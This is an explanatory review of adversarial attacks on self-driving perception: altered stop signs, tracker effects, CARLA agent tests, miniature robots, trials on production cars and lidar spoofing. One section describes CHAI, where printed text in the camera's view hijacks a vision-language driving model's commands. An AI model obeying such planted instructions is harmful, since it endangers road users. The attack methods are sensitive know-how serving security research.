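| 1 | 320 | Two specialists, who finished on the last of the 42 days |
| 2 | 343 | In the lead when the eventual winners changed their plan |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to query the detectors heavily and build a copy to practise on, but when they saw how few queries the leading team had used, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and the person in third place used almost twice as many as the winners. The winners took far longer, although their 42 days overstates their effort because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four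 leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, according to the slides, and none counted human labour.

One account of Facebook's spam defences shows why fooling one model is often not enough. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account is genuine, and the third looks for unusual behaviour. The fourth contains the classifiers that researchers usually attack, which examine the content. A spammer has to get past all four layers and often cannot tell which one stopped the message. An attacker who submits thousands of test images to find a weakness in the classifier will probably be stopped at the first layer.

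### From phishing pages to road signs

The economic argument also applies quite well to vehicles. A stolen password is worth the same however the page got past the detector, so a phisher will use the cheapest method that works. Similarly, someone who only wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense for a criminal is in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than in calculating an adversarial example. Attacking a single road sign doesn't require such a tool, so a sophisticated attack may be relatively cheaper there than in phishing.

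Motives differ much more. Phishers make money, can repeat a successful trick thousands of times, and lose little when a page fails. Few people could profit from making a vehicle miss a stop sign, except perhaps someone staging a crash to claim compensation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, drawn mainly from MITRE's ATLAS, and raises similar doubts about motive. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had fooled a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

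Attacks on vehicles should be much rarer than phishing because they bring no profit, but that does not show what form they would take. A covert attacker might want the result of an attack on a vehicle to look like an accident, an aim that few, if any, of the attackers in a phishing detector's logs share. A single failure can also do far more harm in a vehicle, where one missed stop sign can kill someone, than in a spam filter, which is doing well if it lets through only one message in 10,000.

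Facebook's first three layers have no real counterpart on a street. Nobody needs an account to put a sticker on a sign, and a car cannot detect that the same person has tried 50 different stickers that week. But the attacker has to go to the sign, do the work by hand and avoid being seen, which also limits the number of attempts. An attacker interested in driver assistance could avoid these limits by buying the car and testing signs on private land. Robotaxis are harder to practise on because the companies do not sell them.

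Of the attacks practitioners described, sabotaged labelling would carry over most directly to vehicles. Vehicle perception models also learn from pictures labelled by people, some of whom may fear automation just as much. They would not need access to a vehicle or knowledge of how the model works. If they mislabelled only a rare type of sign, the developer might not notice.

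## What simulations and small-scale vehicles show about attacks

An altered or mislabelled sign endangers people only if a vehicle drives differently because of it. Few experiments have tested this, as most stop once a model gives the wrong output. Those that go further usually use a simulator or a vehicle small enough to carry. Their results range from no effect on driving to almost complete failure.

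### What the usual experiment measures

In a typical component-level experiment, researchers print an altered stop sign, film it from several distances and angles, and run an object detector on every frame of the video. They then report the frame-wise success rate:

success rate = frames in which the detector misses the sign / all frames

If the detector misses the sign in 70 of 100 frames, the attack's success rate is 70%. The rate is the same whether the misses are consecutive or scattered, although 70 in a row are far more dangerous. Some researchers therefore also report the highest success rate in any *n* consecutive frames. Neither measure involves a vehicle reacting to the detector's output.

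Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers, almost all from 2017 to 2021, containing 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of the 63 (25.4%) came with any measurement of how the vehicle drove. For attacks and defences involving object detection by camera, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. In comparable reviews of attacks on drones and on speech recognition, the corresponding shares were 100% and 94%.

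The difference is partly due to the price of an automated test vehicle, which Shen and colleagues put at about $250,000, and the considerable work needed to adapt even a free simulator. They excluded papers that altered digital images without showing that anyone could do the same on a road, so the share in the wider literature was probably even lower.

The later taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues covers only attacks that affect the vehicle. They define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's surroundings and makes it depart from its functional or safety requirements. Their search retrieved 9,748 papers, and filtering by journal and conference left 1,125. They built the taxonomy on 21 papers, some of which they may have found through other papers' references. Because they also selected for quality and relevance, the share of papers they kept doesn't measure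 how often researchers test whole vehicles, but it suggests that such tests were still uncommon at the start of 2024.

### How a driving system absorbs errors

A detector examines one frame at a time, but a vehicle can keep a record of a sign after the detector misses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains how the next component, the tracker, links detections from successive frames into a "track" with an estimated position and speed. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found the object in *H* consecutive frames, which filters out false alarms. It deletes the track only after *R* frames without a matching detection, which covers brief misses. The paper cites a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for *H* and two seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

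An example with a less patient tracker shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attack makes the detector miss a sign in each frame with probability 0.7, and that the tracker drops the sign after ten straight misses. If the misses are independent, the probability that any given run of ten frames consists entirely of misses is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. A longer approach gives the attacker more chances: the probability of at least one such run is about 19% in 30 frames and 39% in 60. With the recommended 60-frame rule, however, the chance that a given run of 60 frames contains only misses is about one in two billion. Even an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames would have only a 30% chance. This is why Jia and colleagues say that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98%.

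Independence is a generous assumption, because consecutive frames show nearly the same picture in nearly the same light. Suppose the detector still misses the sign in 70% of frames overall, but after one miss it also misses the next frame with probability 0.95. The probability of ten straight misses then becomes

0.7 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.44

A 70% frame-wise success rate can therefore mean either a 3% or a 44% chance of losing the sign, and readers can't tell which if a paper reports only that rate.

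Requiring six consecutive detections before creating a track can help the attacker. If the detector finds the sign in only 30% of frames from the start, and the misses are independent, the chance of detecting it in all six frames of a given run is 0.07%. The tracker may then never register the sign. An attacker would therefore gain most from hiding the sign at long range, before a track exists.

Other sensors can make up for some of the camera's misses. Lidar or radar may detect a pedestrian the camera missed, but neither can read a stop sign.

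The planner can also tolerate some missed detections, depending on distance and speed. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a braking distance of about 15 metres at 30 mph. A vehicle that could have detected the sign at 25 metres therefore has 10 metres to spare, or about 0.75 seconds (22 frames). If the misses end within that time, the vehicle brakes later but can still stop. A faster vehicle needs more distance to brake and has fewer frames in which to detect the sign, but the attacker also has fewer frames in which to make the tracker drop it.

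### Stop-sign attacks against a complete pipeline

Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks in a simulator, using a driving system with a detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller. They ran 45 set-ups, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 mph with three kinds of weather and three kinds of lighting. The attacks were very effective against the detector, and one, ShapeShifter, hid the stop sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. But ShapeShifter made the vehicle cross the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two attacks never did.

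Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tracker. The vehicle had registered the sign from farther away and was still tracking it when the attack began to work. A rough calculation gives the same pattern. At 30 frames per second and constant speed, a vehicle spends about 67 frames in the last 10 metres at 10 mph, 45 at 15 mph and 22 at 30 mph. Only the 10 mph approach lasts long enough for a 60-frame tracker to drop the sign.

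A simulated camera may not respond to a printed sign as a real one does. To check this, Shen and colleagues compared detection results for the ShapeShifter attack from 20 real approaches to a sign with those from a similar simulated road. The correlation averaged 0.75, with a low of 0.62. This is reasonable support for the simulator, though the comparison covered only one attack and only the detector's output.

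Wang and colleagues reduced their dependence on simulated images by printing full-size altered signs, standing them beside a real road, and filming them with a phone at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. Earlier researchers had often filmed while moving straight towards the sign, which cars on the road don't do. The team measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands, then matched those rates in simulation by randomly removing the sign from the detector's output. The rest of the system came from established projects, including the lane-following planner from Apollo (the Chinese company Baidu's driving software) and speed control from OpenPilot (an open-source driver-assistance system).

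The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs of each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks' success rates against the detectors were 71.2%, 53.3%, 53.1%, 41.0% and 5.2%, but the vehicle never crossed the stop line. With 30 runs per combination, the 95% upper bound on each violation rate is about 10%, so the result doesn't rule out violations.

The paper's measurements also show that a component-level rate can be misleading. These detection rates are for the RP₂ attack against the YOLO v2 detector, the combination with the 71.2% success rate.

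| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the nine bands | 33.6% | 28.8% |

The 71.2% is 100% minus the 28.8% in the last row. But by the same measure, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, because it could not detect any sign more than 25 metres away. The attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. An attack's success rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the detector fails without the attack.

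The experiment removed detections at random within each band, which assumes that misses are independent. Correlated misses would have given the attacks a better chance. The attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. None of the original researchers could supply their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two attacks and used the original sign images for the third. Their version of RP₂ scored 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%, but the attack with the 5.2% success rate was probably designed for a differently trained detector.

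The zero violation rate also applies only to attacks designed without considering the rest of the vehicle. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier designers had optimised their patches for sign sizes that do not match what a camera sees during an approach, and had ignored the vehicle's braking and tracking. They report that correcting both raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably percentage points because it started from zero. The tracker and planner offered much less protection against attacks that accounted for them.

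### Attacks on complete driving agents in CARLA

More recent studies use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. Competitors submit driving agents, programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Wong, Li and colleagues, tests attacks on three of these agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. All three use cameras and no lidar. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's internals and could place a patch in the scene, but could not alter the satellite-positioning data.

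Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked against all three agents. In the tests on TCP, a patch optimised for the simulator's colours and lighting succeeded in three runs out of three, while a patch of random noise and one made without the lighting adjustment failed. The researchers had turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch because they bleached its colours in daylight. This gave the patch an advantage that a printed one would not have in real sunlight.

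Steering attacks failed on TCP and NEAT, even though the patches misled the models. Both models output waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should pass through. If these point too far from the next target on the planned route, a hand-written rule overrides them and steers towards the target. The waypoints also pass through a PID controller, a standard formula that turns the difference between the desired and actual course into steering. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rule, the same kind of patch made the vehicle leave its lane. The attack on NEAT still failed with the rule switched off, probably because of the controller. They calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

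The rule checked the direction of travel and could not detect that a stop was unnecessary. Stopping is often safe, so designers have good reason to let a model stop the vehicle easily. An attacker can exploit this to immobilise a robotaxi, as the activists did with traffic cones.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, obtained much more alarming results with two other Leaderboard agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar. They altered only the camera images, in three ways:

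- blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser;
- coloured stripes, of the kind that electromagnetic interference can cause;
- faint digital changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

The attacker could not query the agents or inspect their internal workings. Sahu and colleagues produced all three effects in software, so their experiment doesn't show how easily someone could cause them in a moving car.

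The Leaderboard's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A red-light violation multiplies the score by 0.7 and a collision with another vehicle by 0.6, so a vehicle that finishes the route with two such collisions scores 100 × 0.6² = 36. The table shows the scores under blur, the most consistently harmful of the three.

| Frames blurred (20 per second) | Transfuser | Interfuser |
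|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

When every camera frame was blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and completed 65% of the route. Its lidar worked throughout but did not prevent these failures, perhaps because a model that learns to combine camera and lidar data doesn't necessarily use each as an independent check on the other.

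Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its separate safety controller. The controller also made the vehicle drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the unattacked run, which explains the 74.2.

The other results are much less regular. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine stripe settings, better than with no attack. With the fainter of two levels of digital change, altering every fourth frame reduced Transfuser's score to 1.1, but altering every frame reduced it only to 23.4. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a distortion covers something important. They used a single route of 1,130 metres and report one score for each setting. In heavy simulated traffic, a small difference in timing can decide whether a collision occurs, so many of the smaller differences in score may be due to chance. The collapse under continuous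 blur is too large to dismiss as chance.

They also trained a detector to recognise the three kinds of attack from pairs of consecutive images. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a route not used in training. But the test used the same three kinds of attack as training, and the attacker did not know about the detector, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would detect new attacks.

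### Miniature vehicles

A small robot is a cheap way to test attacks with a real camera, motors and delays. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two such platforms and took their main measurements on a wheeled robot called the Yahboom X3. A model uses images of the road from one camera to predict a point to aim for, and a simple controller steers towards it. The vehicles travel at one to two metres per second. The researchers ran ten trials of each attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

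They measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average. The average deviation without an attack was 0.018.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projected lane lines | The road surface, using a projector | 0.27 |
| One-step adversarial change | The image, inside the software | 0.27 |
| Repeated adversarial change | The image, inside the software | 0.42 |
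| Random noise | The image, inside the software | 0.20 |
| Altered output | The model's answer, inside the software | 0.72 |
| Dropped frames | The flow of images, inside the software | 0.08 |

All of these attacks except the projector assume that the attacker has broken into the vehicle's software. Someone with that access can change the steering command directly. This produced the largest average deviation, but the results varied so much that the difference from normal driving was not statistically significant. The projector, which displayed false lane lines, needed no software access and had about the same effect as the one-step adversarial change. Its results are therefore more relevant to attacks from the roadside.

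The experiment cannot show how much of the 0.42 came from the calculated steps of the repeated adversarial change. Calculating the change took so long that the robot processed 68.5% fewer frames per second, so the delay may have caused some of the steering error. The settings also suggest that most of the change was random noise. Each image started with random changes of up to 1 unit per pixel, and the ten calculated steps could then move a pixel by at most 0.1.

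Low speed makes some attacks look less harmful than they would be on a road. Dropping frames cut the frame rate from 30 per second to roughly 7.5 and hardly affected the steering. At that rate, the robot moves at most 27 centimetres between frames, while a car at 30 mph would travel about 1.8 metres. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the robot's path, so a large steering deviation may have meant a harmless wobble or a departure from the lane.

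### Why the results disagree

| Study | What was driving | What the attacker changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Modular system in a simulator, 10–30 mph | Surface of a stop sign | Violations from one attack of three, only at 10 mph |
| Wang and colleagues | Modular system in a simulator, 25–35 mph | Surface of a stop sign | No violations from existing attacks |
| Wong and colleagues | Three camera-only agents in CARLA | A patch in the scene | All three stopped; two resisted steering attacks |
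| Sahu and colleagues | Two camera-and-lidar agents in CARLA | Whole camera images | Driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 in the worst case |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Miniature camera-only robot | Mostly data inside the software | Steering changed; path not measured |

The attackers had very different capabilities. An altered stop sign affects one object, which the tracker can retain from earlier frames, while blur affects every lane, vehicle and traffic light in view for as long as it lasts. A system could therefore withstand the altered sign and fail under blur without the two results contradicting each other.

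The systems also differed in how they handled wrong model outputs. The stop-sign studies included a tracker, two of the CARLA agents had a rule based on the planned route, and the miniature robot sent its model's output almost directly to the wheels. Typical attacks achieved less against systems with more independent checks between the model and the wheels. This pattern is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same set of attacks against all five systems. The best direct evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who found that switching off a single rule made a failed attack on TCP succeed.

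The studies also defined success differently. Wang and colleagues counted only vehicles that crossed the stop line. Sahu and colleagues deducted points for any violation along more than a kilometre of busy road, and Nguyen and colleagues recorded any change in steering. A small steering change would count as an effect on the miniature robot but not in the stop-sign experiments.

None of these systems is a commercial product. The agents in CARLA date from 2021 to 2023, and commercial systems may have better trackers or additional rules. Trials on cars sold to the public avoid this problem but give researchers far less control over the conditions.

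### Attacks on prediction, planning and control

Attackers can also try to mislead a vehicle about what other road users will do. Shen and colleagues found no attacks on the prediction or planning modules of modular systems in the papers they reviewed. More than 86% of that work concerned perception, which is easier to reach from outside.

Jia and colleagues came close to attacking prediction by making the tracker register a false movement. Their attack shifts a car's detected position slightly to one side, so the tracker calculates a false speed in that direction. The tracker's memory, which protects the vehicle against missed detections, retains this speed after the attack ends. In 20 recorded clips, altering three consecutive frames succeeded almost every time, whereas attacks that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time.

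The danger depends on the direction of the false movement. A parked car that appears to pull out could remain in the tracker's memory for two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. A car ahead that appears to move away would be missing from the tracker for only about 0.2 seconds after the detector recovers. At 30 mph, the vehicle behind would travel less than three metres in that time, so a crash would require a very small gap or a longer attack. Jia and colleagues tested their attack on recorded video, in which no vehicle could brake, and the attack relied on knowledge of the tracker.

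An attacker could also use a real car to mislead the prediction model without interfering with perception. Shen and colleagues suggest studying this, and say the attacker's car would have to keep a consistent appearance, follow an unbroken path and move at a realistic speed. Otherwise, any failure might come from perception. The backdoor described earlier, triggered by another car's speed and position, is one example, but it also requires tampering with the model's training. Without a backdoor, such an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad driving. If somebody deliberately swerves towards a robotaxi and it brakes, that is interference, but the prediction may have been reasonable, and a careful human would have braked too. To call it an adversarial attack, researchers would have to show that the model predicted something the car's movement did not justify.

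Planning depends on knowing where the vehicle is, so false satellite signals are another possible way to attack it. According to Shen and colleagues, such an attack would isolate a weakness in the planner only if the vehicle relied on satellite positioning alone, because a failure in a vehicle that combined several sources might come from the way it combined them. The rule that protected TCP in CARLA also relies on satellite positions, which Wong and colleagues assumed nobody could falsify. An attacker who could do so might turn the rule against the vehicle, because the rule would replace a correct steering decision with a course based on the wrong position.

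Attacks on control, such as altering the miniature robot's steering commands, need access to the vehicle's software, at least in the experiments described here.

### Printed instructions for vision-language models

Vision-language models can also be attacked with written words. They process images and text together, so they may treat the words on a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (2026), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", describes attacks that place such text in the model's view. These attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about driving scenes, such as what the vehicle should do next.

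DriveLM answers in words, and a wrong answer about an image does not move a vehicle or change the next image. The 81.8% is therefore closer to a component-level success rate than to a rate of dangerous driving. In Waymo's design, a printed instruction that misled the vision-language model would still have to get past the faster sensor component and the path-checking layer described earlier, and the DriveLM result does not show whether it could.

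Tracking across frames might protect less against printed words than against altered stop signs. A sticker that hides a sign at one distance may fail at another, which lets the tracker recover. But once printed words are large enough to read, the model may misinterpret them the same way in every frame. Waiting for several consistent frames would then only confirm the error.

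## What trials on production vehicles found

Since 2019, several teams have tested cars, sensors and driver-assistance units sold to the public to learn how production cars would respond to an attack, which tests in simulators and on research robots leave unclear. Such trials are uncommon. Tsuruoka and colleagues explain in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) that researchers run most tests of complete driving systems in simulation because it is cheaper and safer.

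### Early demonstrations

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis and colleagues claim to be the first to have fooled a commercial sign-recognition system with physical signs. They designed the altered signs without access to the car's model and report that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions. These signs were cited earlier as an example of level III evidence.

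In the same year, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road caused Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to steer into the oncoming lane. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team had first found that Autopilot handled broken or partly hidden lane lines well. This tolerance apparently also made it more likely to accept false ones. The researchers had administrator access to the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. They could therefore prepare the attack with far more knowledge than an outsider would have.

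Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. An attentive driver on a quiet road probably would have corrected the steering, but a distracted driver facing traffic might not have had time. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the team's research. It declined to pay a reward for the report, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The South China Morning Post, however, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praising the findings as "solid work".

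The security company McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware and a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. The researchers first designed four stickers using their own image classifier and a webcam. The stickers made the Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, until a short strip of black tape on the "3", which required no calculation to design, was enough.

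The cruise control could take its speed from the signs, so the misreading made the car accelerate. This happened only with the first version of the feature, and only when the driver switched it on by tapping a lever twice. By McAfee's own account, the tester braked well before the car reached 85 mph, so it did not gain the full 50 mph difference between the true limit and the misread one. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* nevertheless reports that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour".

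McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings between four and five months before publishing them. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, which owners could not upgrade. Mobileye argued that the altered sign could fool a person too, and did not consider the trick an attack. It also said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem, and the tape did not work on a 2020 vehicle in what McAfee calls very limited testing. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) quotes Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of threat research, who thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would try this before cars became fully autonomous.

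In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used projected and on-screen images, which leave no physical evidence. They tested a Tesla Model X with two later generations of hardware and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance unit. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a road sign shown briefly in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications. A driver can override such braking only after it has begun, so supervision protects less against a rear-end collision than against gradual acceleration.

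### Thirty attacks on four recent cars

Each of these teams reported a successful attack on one or two products, which is weak evidence of how often published attacks work on other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues investigated this using four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). (Ningfei Wang also led the 2023 stop-sign simulations.) The team agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four cars, but listed five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

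The team chose the three published methods of hiding signs from detectors that had already worked on models other than those used to design them. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt all three, RP₂, SIB and FTE, with advice from the original researchers. Against the models in the original papers, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE performed about as well as published, and SIB did considerably better. The team then used two publicly available detectors to design each attack, printed the results and placed them on signs, hoping they would also work against the cars' unknown software.

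The researchers ran the trials on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away from the sign. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard did not display the sign before the car passed it. An attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the dashboard did not display the limit at the moment of passing, because these cars display a new limit only once it applies. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tested six attacks on each combination, for a total of 30 tests, and ran each test three times.

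| Car | Sign | Attacks that succeeded | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The papers' results were also a poor predictor of which attacks would succeed. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its designers had fooled one commercial vehicle with it, yet it failed in every test. RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, as did one version of SIB.

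Three runs per test are too few to settle any single result, though the low overall rate is better supported. An attack that fails all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (95% upper bound). Wang and colleagues say that more runs would have taken hours, during which the light would have changed, and that earlier teams had made only one attempt per attack.

The researchers also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

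The trials also measured only a dashboard display. A person drove the cars throughout, and no car failed to stop because its software missed the sign. A C2 driver relying on the dashboard would have lost a reminder, but one watching the road would still have seen a stop sign with odd patches on it. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers but do not say whether any changed its software. Owners cannot find out whether their car is the vulnerable one because the names are secret.

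### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed each stationary car a normal sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there in every run. The trackers described earlier keep an object for at most about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign and its position until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

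When a car stores a sign after detecting it once, hiding the sign becomes much harder, because the attack has to work at every distance from which the car could detect it. Faking a sign becomes easier, because one false detection is enough.

The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but the results in the table only weakly support this. C1 had no such memory and still resisted every attack, while the only car fooled by any attack had it. Differences between the cars' detection models must explain at least part of the result. Nobody outside the companies could switch the memory off to test its effect, as Wong and colleagues did with a safety rule in their simulated agent.

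### Measuring success when the car has a memory

Researchers cannot buy a fleet of cars for every new attack, so Wang and colleagues devised two measures that estimate the effect of sign memory from ordinary frame-by-frame results. Let *d* be the distance from which a model can detect the unaltered sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time the car needs to store a sign. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) opportunities to store it. The researchers divide the distance into *n* segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, *f*ᵢ. For hiding attacks and for attacks that make a false sign appear, the measures are

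SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*)

If an attack succeeds in half of the frames at every distance and the car has five opportunities to detect the sign, a hiding attack scores 0.5⁵, or about 3%, because it must succeed every time. An attack that fakes a sign scores 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, because it needs to succeed only once. Both would score 50% on a frame-by-frame average.

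They applied the first measure to printed signs filmed outdoors and analysed by research models.

| Hiding attack | White-box: average over frames | White-box: SysHA | Black-box: average over frames | Black-box: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE loses effectiveness against a car that remembers signs because it works mainly at close range. In the white-box test, it hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within five metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where such a car would have stored the sign. RP₂ scores higher in the black-box test than in the white-box one because the two tests used different target models.

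The new measures correct a mistake, but their values depend heavily on *t*, which nobody knows. The shortest display in the memory experiment was one second, so the cars need at most that long and perhaps much less. For an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames over 30 metres, with the car travelling at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% if the car needs one second to store a sign and about 1% if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues average over this entire range, so their figures are better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would succeed.

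The formula also raises a doubt about the rooftop trials. At 5 mph a car has six times as many opportunities to store the sign as at 30 mph, and the 79% in the example falls to 24%. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work at normal speeds. By the same reasoning, the two successes against C2 are more impressive than they look, because they had to last through a very slow approach. (With an ordinary tracker the effect of speed is the reverse, as in the simulations by Shen and colleagues.)

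By the second measure, SIB's method for faking a stop sign succeeds 87.6% of the time in the white-box test and 64.2% in the black-box test. Both figures are calculated, because the team tested only attacks that hide a sign on the four cars. An obvious next trial would test a false stop sign that a car keeps in memory until it has driven past. McAfee's tape is a third kind of attack, which makes a car read one sign as another. Its effect on a car that keeps signs in memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, a question Wang and colleagues leave for future research.

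### Older and newer lidar

Lidar sensors are also sold separately, so researchers can attack the real product without buying a car. An attacker's laser can add false points to a lidar's data or remove real ones. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes trials in which a roadside device about 15 feet away removed stationary obstacles and moving pedestrians from the data of moving vehicles and robots. The laser had to match the sensor's timing precisely and follow the vehicle as it moved, which the team managed only when the vehicle was moving slowly.

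In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidar models from older and newer generations, whereas earlier studies had relied largely on a single older model. The existing method of removing objects from lidar data did not work on newer units, but the researchers found another that did. Newer lidar therefore protects against a particular published attack, and that protection may last only until someone adapts the attack. The same may be true of Mobileye's newer cameras, since McAfee tested them only against an attack developed on the old ones.

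### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies have used real vehicles, but most of those were not production cars. At the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich won the best-paper award for their work on "perspective-shift attacks", which they tested on an autonomous research vehicle. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they used a film that bends light to turn a sensor's field of view sideways. A shift of 20 degrees seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar-based motion estimation, and could send a vehicle into the opposite lane. Object detectors placed objects in the wrong positions but remained almost as confident as before. An attacker has to get the film in front of the sensor, which requires closer access than altering a sign does.

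Another study at the conference comes closer to showing an effect on driving but has the same limitation. Yahia, Alla and colleagues used ordinary mirrors to create phantom obstacles in a lidar's data and to hide real ones. They traced the errors through a complete vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, up to emergency braking. The attack worked with a mirror costing less than $60. Manufacturers' own software might filter out such reflections better or worse than Autoware did.

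The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes stereo-vision research that does not clearly qualify as a production-vehicle trial either. Stereo systems estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras, and repeated patterns such as stripes can make them match the wrong parts. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. They tested several sensors and used a real vehicle at the university's controlled site, but the announcement names no production car or manufacturer. The full study is due in November 2026. Sara Rampazzi, who led it, notes that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

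In a VehicleSec study, Asavisanu and colleagues fooled two commercial systems that read licence plates rather than drive cars. They altered the image on less than 6.2% of a digital licence plate, a small electronic screen that motorists can buy. The attack could help a driver avoid a toll or a police camera, so its motive is more obvious than that of most attacks on perception.

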